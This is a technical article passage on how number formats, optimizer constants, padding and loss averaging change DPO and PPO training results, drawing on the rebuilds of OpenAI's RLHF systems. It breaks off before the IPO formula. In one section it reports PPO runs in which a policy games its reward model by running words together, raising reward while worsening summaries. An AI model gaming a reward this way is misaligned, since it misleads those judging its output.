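# How infrastructure choices change preference optimization results

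## Preference optimization and the software that runs it

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another model. Developers use preference optimization late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons to train a scoring model, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

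Papers define preference optimization methods by a loss, the formula whose value training lowers. To train a model with that formula, software has to turn text into numbers, divide the work among processors, round every intermediate result and write the trained weights to disk. The formula does not specify most details of these steps, and some of those details change the trained model. Understanding how requires the formulas, the path the data take through the software, and a little arithmetic about rounding.

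### From pairs to a trained model

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives prompts with good answers and learns to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Training then uses two copies of the resulting model. It keeps updating the weights $\theta$ of one copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$, and measures how far the policy has moved from the other, a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

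Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard RLHF pipeline that follows. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. Engineers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Behind this loss stands the Bradley–Terry model of choice: the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' hidden scores. In the last stage the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score minus a penalty,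 $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for drifting away from the reference model.

The usual algorithm for that last stage has been PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of sampled answers, so the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. A probability ratio tracks the drift for each token:

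$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt together with all the earlier tokens, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it sampled the answer. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the token turned out than expected, and PPO computes it using a second trained network, the value model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20 percent on the same batch brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and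 the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

GRPO, a later variant of PPO, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

DPO needs neither a reward model nor freshly sampled answers. Its derivation starts from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty, for which mathematicians have long known the exact solution:

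$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up according to its reward. $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice. Solving for the reward gives a sum of two terms: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that answer, and $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share a prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ drops out. With the trainable policy in place of the unknown best one, the loss is

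$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset and $h(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Each $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability of a whole answer, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The margin $u$ grows as the policy comes to favor the preferred answer more than the reference model does. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. The gradient of the loss is

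$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the gradient weight, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF as "how wrong" the model is on that pair. At the start, the policy and the reference are the same model, so $u = 0$ and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls toward 0 as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly and rises toward 1 if it ranks the pair badly wrong. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

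### One pair on its way through the software

TRL is a widely used open-source training library from the company Hugging Face. Its documentation page *DPO Trainer* gives an example pair in which the prompt is a question about the color of the sky, the chosen answer is "It is blue" and the rejected answer is "It is green."

The dataset stores each preference pair as a structured record of who spoke and what they wrote. A chat template turns the record into one string, with markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. TRL applies the template automatically to conversational records but not to plain text, so the dataset's format determines which string the model trains on. Papers generally name the dataset but often omit the template and any system message it inserts.

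Next, the tokenizer splits the string into tokens and replaces each with an integer. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence. The sky example fits within this limit, but a long answer to a long prompt loses its ending, including the marker that teaches the model to stop. Papers seldom report the length limit or which end of the sequence the software cuts.

GPUs work on rectangular batches, so the software fills out shorter sequences with padding tokens and uses a mask, a grid of ones and zeros, to record which positions count. If the tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-text token instead. A mask that excluded every end-of-text token would then also exclude the one that marks the real end of the answer. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from the same course, lists mishandled end tokens as a common silent error, in which the program runs normally but the model learns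 the wrong thing. Papers also rarely report whether the end token counts toward the loss.

In the forward pass, the policy and the reference model each process both answers and produce a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Most of the multiplication uses a 16-bit number format, and some of it runs in fused kernels, which are GPU routines that carry out several operations at once. TRL can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training starts, so the two models need not run at the same time. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* estimates that this halves peak memory use. A paper may well report the model and the number of GPUs but omit the number format, the kernels, and when and how the reference model ran.

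To get log-probabilities, the code shifts the logits by one position, because the output at position $t$ predicts the token at $t+1$. It applies a log-softmax, which converts scores into log-probabilities, picks out the value for the token that actually comes next, multiplies by the mask and sums the results. Taking a softmax and then a logarithm is mathematically equivalent but loses precision on small probabilities. Lambert's sample code converts the logits to 32-bit numbers before the log-softmax, but researchers rarely report whether their code does the same. Mistakes in these steps still produce plausible numbers, and how much damage they do depends on the method. If the mask wrongly includes the prompt, the prompt's log-probability cancels out of $u$ in DPO because it is identical for both answers. In PPO it stays in the loss, so the gradient includes tokens that the model did not generate.

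The loss takes four sums, one for each combination of model and answer. The appendix to the DPO paper gives this step as a short PyTorch function. Its inputs are log-probabilities that other code has already computed, so everything from the template to the mask happens before the function runs. The remaining choice is how the program averages over a batch, particularly when the batch is split across several GPUs.

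The backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight. A batch of 64 pairs seldom fits on one GPU, so the software processes it in pieces and combines their gradients. TRL scales the combined gradient down if its norm exceeds 1.0. Papers tend to give the batch size but omit how the pieces were weighted, the precision of the sum and the limit on the norm.

With the gradient in hand, the optimizer changes the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by

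$$\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon_{\text{Adam}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and has no connection with PPO's clipping range. The gradient's size appears above and below the line, so it largely cancels, and a steady gradient moves the weight by about $\eta$ per step whether it is large or small. Many systems add these steps to a 32-bit copy of the weights, the master weights, and derive a 16-bit copy for the next forward pass. Readers of a paper usually cannot tell whether a run had master weights.

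Finally, the program saves the weights, often rounding them again, and a different program loads the file to generate the answers that evaluators grade. The model with the published score can therefore differ slightly from the one that the optimizer last updated. Papers usually also omit the file's number format and which program loaded it.

### Method, hyperparameters and infrastructure

When one trained model beats another, the method, the hyperparameters, or the infrastructure may be responsible. The method is the loss, such as DPO's or PPO's. Hyperparameters are the numbers that researchers put into the loss and the optimizer, expect to tune, and normally report. For example, Rafailov and colleagues report $\beta = 0.1$ (0.5 for summarization), a batch size of 64, the RMSprop optimizer, and a learning rate that rises to 0.000001 over 150 steps. Infrastructure is everything else needed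 to run the training.

If computers never rounded, changing $\beta$ would still change the trained model, but changing the number format, the kernel or the number of GPUs would not. By this partial test, the numerical choices are clearly infrastructure. Templates and length limits fail the test because they alter the training text. For practical purposes they still belong with infrastructure, because a library usually sets them and authors seldom treat them as part of the experiment.

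People disagree about where hyperparameters end and infrastructure begins, and optimizer constants are one unclear case. Someone who runs DPO with TRL's default settings gets the original paper's $\beta$ and peak learning rate, but with AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of RMSprop, and with no warmup. Adam's constant $\beta_2$, which controls how slowly the running average of squared gradients forgets, is even easier to overlook. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, note that PyTorch's default is 0.999, while the developers of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OLMo models trained with 0.95. They prove that a single Adam step cannot exceed 10 times the learning rate with 0.999, or about 1.4 times with 0.95. The arithmetic is the same whether an author chose $\beta_2$ or it came with the library, but it is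 fair to call it a hyperparameter in the first case and infrastructure in the second.

Loss averaging is harder to classify as an implementation detail or part of the algorithm. Lambert gives an example with two answers, one of 5 tokens and one of 10, in which every token has a loss of 1 except the last, which has a loss of 10. Averaging within each answer and then across answers gives 2.35, and each token of the short answer counts twice as much as a token of the long one. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2, with equal weight for every token. Dividing each answer's total by a fixed maximum length, here 10, and then averaging across answers gives 1.65. The token losses are the same in all three cases, but the rules push answer length in different directions because averaging within each answer gives long answers a weaker signal per token. Lambert teaches the choice in a lecture on implementation,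 while other researchers have published versions of it as new algorithms. TRL lists a DPO loss divided by the number of tokens as a separate loss type and credits the paper that proposed it.

Hyperparameters and methods also interact, which makes their effects hard to separate cleanly. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how strongly a training run's change in weights alters a model's predictions, compared with a random change of the same size. In runs from an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, using a length-normalized DPO loss at a constant learning rate, this ratio was about 2,200 with a batch of 128 pairs and about 500 with a batch of 8. With the standard DPO loss on a smaller Qwen model, changing the batch size from 8 to 128 made no clear difference. Because the models also differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Still, a setting that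 did no harm under one loss may do harm under another.

### Number formats and the half-spacing rule

Computers store most model weights as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the remaining bits hold a fraction that places the number within that scale. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can represent, and more fraction bits shrink the gaps between them.

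| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbors near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000000019 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000015 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000122 |

Both 16-bit formats take half the memory of fp32. Training software mostly uses bf16, which covers almost the same range as fp32 and so rarely overflows. But bf16 is less precise, with only two or three significant decimal digits.

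The bf16 format has seven fraction bits, which divide each interval between neighboring powers of two into $2^7 = 128$ equal cells. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers is therefore $2^{e-7}$. Suppose the optimizer adds an update to a weight that is already a bf16 number, and the software rounds the sum to the nearest bf16 number. If the update is smaller than half the gap, the sum rounds back to the original weight.

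Relative to the weight, half a gap shrinks from $|w|/256$ at the bottom of the interval to almost $|w|/512$ at the top. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives the same bounds: rounding erases every update smaller than $|w|/512$ and, for some weights, updates of up to $|w|/256$.

A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ (0.015625) and $2^{-5}$ (0.03125), where neighboring bf16 values are $2^{-13}$ (about 0.000122) apart. A step must be about half that gap, 0.000061, to change the weight. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, an Adam step is about 0.0000005, which is about 122 times too small. If bf16 is the only copy, the optimizer can take the same step 10,000 times without changing the weight, because each sum rounds back to the starting value. With fp32 master weights, neighboring values near 0.02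 are only 0.0000000019 apart, so every step registers, and after about 122 steps in one direction the accumulated change moves the bf16 copy to its next value.

These numbers are typical for a language model. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between about 0.010 and 0.018 in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. *Draw Once* (2026) estimates that a typical step at a learning rate of 0.000001 is about a hundredth of the gap between neighboring bf16 values. Shiromani calculated that in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with weights stored only in bf16, 99 percent of the weights can never move at a learning rate of 0.0000005. The share is about 90 percent at ten times that rate and 36 to 46 percent at a hundred times that rate. In SFT and DPO runs at the two lower rates, adding fp32 master weights to the same recipe moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far.

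A user can end up with either fp32 or bf16 weights without noticing. TRL's DPO trainer loads the weights in fp32 by default when the user gives it a model's name. If the user instead loads the model first and passes it to the trainer, the weights are in the format specified by the model's configuration file, which has been the default for Hugging Face's general loading function since version 5 of its Transformers library. For many released models, that format is bf16. The two runs can have the same loss, data and reported hyperparameters.

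### How a small log-probability error reaches the loss

Rounding also introduces errors into the log-probabilities computed in the forward pass. An error of 0.01 per token is a realistic assumption. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports that the log-probabilities a training program and a text-generation program assigned to the same tokens differed by about 0.01 on average, an instance of training-inference mismatch. DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, so the total error for a 300-token answer depends on how 300 such errors combine.

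If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens: $0.01 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 0.17$. If they all have the same sign, the sum is $0.01 \times 300 = 3.0$. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives the error in the margin $u$, which is 0.017 in the independent case and 0.30 in the same-sign case.

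At the start of training, when the correct gradient weight is 0.5, the independent errors move it to 0.496 or 0.504, a change of less than 1 percent. The same-sign errors move it to 0.426 or 0.574, a change of 15 percent. The relative error grows later in training. For a pair that the policy has learned to rank with a margin of 2, the correct weight is 0.119, and a same-sign error changes it to 0.091 or 0.154. A larger $\beta$ also increases the error. At the value of 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same error of 3.0 becomes 1.5 after multiplication by $\beta$, which moves an initial weight of 0.5 to 0.18 or 0.82. Errors in the weight make a pair count for too much or too little, but they do not reverse which answer the update favors.

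All of this assumes that the error enters only one of the four log-probabilities in $u$. Often it enters two, because the policy and the reference model process the same answer. If both run through the same code, in the same number format and with the same padding, then much of the error is common to both. Call the common part $e$:

$$\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + e\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + e\big) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

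Rounding error that the policy and the reference model share cancels, whatever its size. The cancellation is complete at the first step, when the two models have identical weights, and becomes less exact as training changes the policy and its rounding errors start to differ from the reference model's. It can fail from the start if the reference log-probabilities came from an earlier run that used a different kernel or number format.

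A same-sign error that affects only the policy can cancel between the preferred and the rejected answer only if they are equally long. If the answers have 300 and 200 tokens and the error is 0.01 per token, a difference of 1.0 remains, or 0.1 after multiplication by $\beta = 0.1$. The numerical error then acts as a small, unintended preference about length.

The DPO loss at the first training step provides an easy check. If the policy and the reference model start out identical, $u$ must be zero and the loss must equal $\log 2$, about 0.693. Any other value means that the two models did not go through the same computation. The check cannot detect a mistake that both models share, such as the wrong chat template. The loss then still starts at 0.693, but the policy trains on text in a format that its users will never send.

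## Reproducing OpenAI's RLHF results in PyTorch

Checking the first loss value can reveal an error inside one program. Rebuilding a published system in another framework allows a stricter test, because engineers can give both programs the same data and compare the results number by number. Shengyi Huang led two such rebuilds of OpenAI's early RLHF work, published in 2023 and 2024. The models are small and old by current standards, but in the 2023 rebuild, a large difference in training came from one constant in the optimizer, and TRL's PPO trainer still builds on the 2024 rebuild.

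OpenAI's original 2019 program used TensorFlow 1 to train GPT-2 models to continue text in a positive or descriptive style. Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rewrote it in PyTorch and described the work in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). For comparison, they first got the old program running, which required eight GPUs of one particular model with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Part of OpenAI's dataset had been corrupted or lost, so they substituted similar text. The two programs then produced nearly identical learning curves on both style tasks. The team did not reproduce OpenAI's 2019 summarization work, because a run took almost four days and the results were brittle.

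### Where epsilon enters Adam

While matching the programs, Huang and his coauthors found that PyTorch and TensorFlow implement Adam differently. Both start from Adam's two running averages, of each weight's gradient $g_t$ and of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, by default 0.9 and 0.999, have nothing to do with the $\beta$ of DPO or the KL penalty. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small during the first steps. Adam corrects them by dividing:

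$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

PyTorch then updates the weights by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is short for $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$. TensorFlow uses

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t} \cdot \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \hat\epsilon}.$$

Both rules come from *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), the paper that introduced the optimizer. *Adam* gives PyTorch's version as the main algorithm and TensorFlow's as a slightly more efficient order of computation, with a hat on the second constant because it is a different quantity. The libraries' settings don't show this difference, since both are called epsilon and default to 0.00000001. A comment in TensorFlow's *adam.py* points out that its epsilon is the paper's "epsilon hat", but someone who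 copies a setting from one program to another has little reason to read it.

To compare the rules, divide the top and bottom of TensorFlow's fraction by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the same number $\epsilon$ in both settings, TensorFlow's update becomes

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon / \sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

Only the last term differs from PyTorch's rule. At the first step, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the square root is about 0.032, so TensorFlow in effect uses an epsilon 32 times as large. The factor falls to 10 at step 10, to 3.2 at step 100 and to 1.3 at step 1,000. A larger epsilon makes the step smaller, so PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. Because the factor keeps changing, no fixed epsilon in PyTorch can reproduce TensorFlow's behavior.

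The size of the effect depends on how large the gradient is relative to epsilon. The table shows the step as a percentage of the learning rate for a weight with a constant gradient. It uses an epsilon of 0.00001, the value in Huang and his coauthors' example.

| Gradient | PyTorch, any step | TensorFlow, step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
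| 0.00001 | 50% | 3% | 9% | 24% | 44% |
| 0.0000001 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.31% | 0.79% |

For a gradient equal to epsilon, PyTorch's first step is 16 times as large as TensorFlow's. OpenAI's program lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over the run, so PyTorch's larger steps come when the learning rate is near its highest. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value that several developers of large models prefer, TensorFlow's effective epsilon starts at only 4.5 times PyTorch's and is within about 4 percent of it by step 50.

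### The test on recorded data

Reinforcement learning programs are hard to compare because they generate their own training data. Once two policies differ slightly, they generate different answers and diverge further. Huang and his coauthors avoided this by training their program on prompts, answers and rewards recorded from OpenAI's. They also wrote a PyTorch optimizer that follows TensorFlow's update rule, and measured how far each version of the optimizer moved the policy after two epochs.

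| Measurement | OpenAI's program | PyTorch with its own Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Fraction of ratios clipped | 0.0046 | 0.020 | 0.0052 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's own Adam, the KL divergence was about six times as large, and PPO clipped more than four times as many ratios. One token became 1.81 times as probable, although the clipping range ended at 1.2. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) explains why clipping cannot prevent such a jump. Every ratio equals 1 before the first update, so the clipped and unclipped losses have the same gradient, and the optimizer alone determines the size of that update.

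Copying TensorFlow's rule removed almost all of the difference. The remaining gap in KL divergence, about 1 percent, is a rough upper limit on what all the other differences between the two programs contributed in this test. But the test was small. The three clipped fractions may represent just 7, 31 and 8 clipped tokens, since all three are whole multiples of 1/1,536 and 64 answers of 24 tokens contain 1,536 tokens.

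In complete training runs, the effect depended on the model. With GPT-2, the two versions of Adam performed about equally well. With the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused larger early spikes in both the reward and the KL divergence from the original model. In one random seed on the positive-style task, the KL divergence reached 17.5. OpenAI's program adjusted the penalty coefficient to keep the divergence near 6, but it could change the coefficient by only about a fifth per 10,000 steps.

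The Hugging Face post does not explain why the larger model suffered more. NVIDIA's *Epsilon ε in Adam optimizer*, a guide for engineers, suggests a reason. Gradients usually get smaller as networks get deeper, and epsilon noticeably affects the step until the gradient is about a thousand times as large as epsilon. More of GPT-2 XL's weights may therefore have had gradients in the range where the two rules give different steps. Nobody has published the gradient sizes from these runs, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

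Adam's epsilon matters in DPO as well. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that some DPO runs suddenly diverged and that a larger epsilon made this less common. The suggested explanation is that a tiny epsilon makes Adam take nearly full-size steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. NVIDIA's guide gives the opposite advice for training large models, where an epsilon as small as $10^{-15}$ has worked better than the default. The two recommendations concern different kinds of training, and both sources note that adjusting the learning rate can partly offset a change in epsilon.

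### The TL;DR rebuild and its failed seeds

OpenAI's next RLHF system, from 2020, summarized Reddit posts. Its dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put before a summary. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this system using open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 116,722 human-written summaries, fitted a reward model to 92,858 comparisons, and ran PPO for a million sampled summaries. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 at every stage, whereas OpenAI had tuned the rate for each one.

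Results improved with model size. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time, and both larger sizes outperformed a 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

Huang and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline with four random seeds at each size. In two of the four PPO runs at 1B, the policy learned to run words together without spaces. KL divergence from the fine-tuned model reached about 50 and 85 in these runs, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Yet they succeeded by the training objective, since their reward was higher even after subtracting the KL penalty. The reward model was probably part of the problem, because at 1B it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent at 2.8B and 77 percent at 6.9B.

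All four runs used the same code and settings. A researcher who tested an implementation change at this size with one seed per version could easily mistake a failed seed for an effect of the change. The 17.5 that GPT-2 XL reached with PyTorch's Adam may also be due to the seed, although the recorded-data test independently supports the mechanism.

Huang and colleagues also used the same codebase to compare DPO with reward modeling. They trained DPO models on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order and with the same optimizer settings. They then measured how often each model scored the preferred summary higher in unseen pairs, using DPO's log-probability ratios as its scores. DPO did worse at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suspected several causes, including that DPO's loss covers every token of an answer while the reward model's loss covers only the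 last token.

### Smaller details, from the largest measured effect to the smallest

Reward whitening was the only one of the smaller details that Huang and colleagues fully ablated, training models with and without it while keeping everything else fixed. Whitening a batch of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. OpenAI's code then added the mean back for rewards but not for advantages. Models trained with reward whitening scored lower with the judge and wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions scored about the same, so most of the apparent loss in quality came from the change in length.

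To make a model's choices less random, a program can divide the logits by a temperature below 1, such as 0.7, before it samples. The training code has to apply the same division when it computes log-probabilities, or it scores the answers under a different distribution from the one that produced them. In an informal test without published numbers, Huang and his coauthors left the division out of the 2023 rebuild, and the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

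Whitening also gives slightly different results in TensorFlow and PyTorch. For the nine rewards 1.2, 1.3, ..., 2.0, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.6. TensorFlow's function divides this by nine and gets a variance of 0.0667. PyTorch's default divides by eight, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample, and gets 0.0750. The whitened rewards are therefore 6 percent less spread out in PyTorch. The difference shrinks to about 0.03 percent for 1,536 tokens, so it is almost certainly harmless in a real batch, though neither rebuild tested its effect on training.

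Padding side had the smallest measured effect. Reward model training put padding after the text, but generation in PPO required it before the prompt. In the 6.9B reward model, switching sides changed the average score by about −0.0005, which is about 0.03 percent of the standard deviation of scores on the validation data (1.9). Larger changes in individual scores could cancel out in the average, and current kernels can have their own padding effects.

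### Details without an ablation

Several other choices have a clear argument behind them, but neither rebuild tested them in a controlled run. One is turning off dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero on each training pass. Dropout makes two passes through identical weights give different log-probabilities, so PPO's ratio, which should be exactly 1 before the first update on a batch, scatters around 1. An increase of just over 0.18 in a token's log-probability pushes the ratio above 1.2, where a token with a positive advantage no longer contributes to the gradient. The noise also enters the KL penalty. OpenAI switched dropout off for policy training in 2019, and Huang and colleagues switched it off at every stage.

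If fine-tuning code uses the end-of-text token for padding and masks every copy of it, the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues report that models trained this way often keep writing, but give no rate. They added a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries. Mistakes in chat templates can cause a similar failure.

Reusing the end-of-text token for padding would also have affected their reward model. Their code finds the score by locating the first padding token and stepping back one position, which should land on the end-of-text token. If the two tokens were the same, the code would land on the last word instead. The reward model's training covers only the score at the end of the text, and its scores elsewhere are mostly negative. In one summary they print, the score is 0.65 at the end-of-text token and 0.24 one position earlier.

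Unfinished answers are a related problem because the reward model has no trained score for text without an end token. The 2019 program required a period between the 16th and 24th tokens and otherwise replaced the score with −1. Huang and colleagues inferred that OpenAI's 2020 system did something similar with the end token, because its summaries always ended in time. But −1 is a penalty only if finished answers score higher. In one of their examples, a 6.9B reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary from a 1B model before PPO. A fixed −1 would score an unfinished answer above that summary, which would reward the policy for failing to stop.

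They also found that OpenAI's 2020 paper omits a square root from the formula for the reward model's starting weights, a mistake they could detect only from the code. For a model with internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, following the paper would make those weights 64 times smaller than following the code. Nobody has reported whether this changes the trained reward model.

### What later software kept

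According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, TRL's PPO code implements the 2024 rebuild, though the library now keeps that code in an experimental section. Many of its defaults come from the summarization experiment, including a KL coefficient of 0.05, a learning rate of 0.000003 and a sampling temperature of 0.7. The default answer length of 53 tokens comes from the longest human-written summary in the TL;DR data, as counted by Pythia's tokenizer, so a user training a chatbot has to know to change it.

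TRL supports reward whitening but leaves it off by default. For unfinished answers, an optional setting now subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward model's score instead of replacing the score. TRL has also dropped the adaptive KL coefficient from 2019. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most modern implementations keep the coefficient fixed, and that open-source tools still differ widely in such details.

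Later implementations did not keep TensorFlow's version of Adam. The 2024 rebuild used AdamW with an epsilon of 0.00001 and does not list the TensorFlow rule among its 25 details. PyTorch's *Adam* documentation still gives the rule with the larger early steps. TRL's PPO trainer uses the general default epsilon of 0.00000001 unless users change it. Hugging Face tested the trainer with one run at 1B parameters. GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent before PPO. The trainer can therefore work at a size where two of Huang's four seeds failed, but a single run cannot show how often.

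### PPO's lead over its predecessor

The same question had come up earlier about PPO itself. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO as a simpler replacement for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence of each update directly. Engstrom and colleagues found nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They trained simulated robots with both algorithms, with and without such additions, and averaged each result over at least 80 training runs.

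On a one-legged hopping task, PPO with the additions scored 2,513 and plain TRPO scored 2,043. TRPO with similar additions scored 2,466, while PPO without them scored 2,142, so most of PPO's lead came from the additions. On a humanoid walking task, TRPO with additions beat standard PPO by 1,030 to 806. PPO with its clipping removed and its additions retuned came close to standard PPO on two of the three tasks, whereas the original PPO paper reported a very poor result without clipping.

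Engstrom and colleagues distinguish these additions, which deliberately change the algorithm, from implementation choices such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The Adam case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the choice of framework unintentionally changed the size of the updates. Their comparison of PPO and TRPO also favored TRPO somewhat, because they searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but used OpenAI's standard set for PPO. Because of limited computing power, they tested all combinations of only four of the nine additions, so the individual contributions of the other five remain unknown.

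## The IPO loss that was summed instead of averaged

Most of PPO's measured lead over TRPO came from additions in its code. An implementation can also make a method perform worse. In January 2024, Hugging Face used its TRL library to compare three preference losses, DPO, IPO and KTO. TRL at first computed the IPO loss from the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities, and Hugging Face then changed the code to average them.

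Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) came from a team at DeepMind that saw a risk of overfitting in DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, so training can always lower it by widening the margin further. IPO gives the gap a finite target. With $h(y)$ again standing for the log-probability of an answer under the policy minus that under the reference model, the loss is

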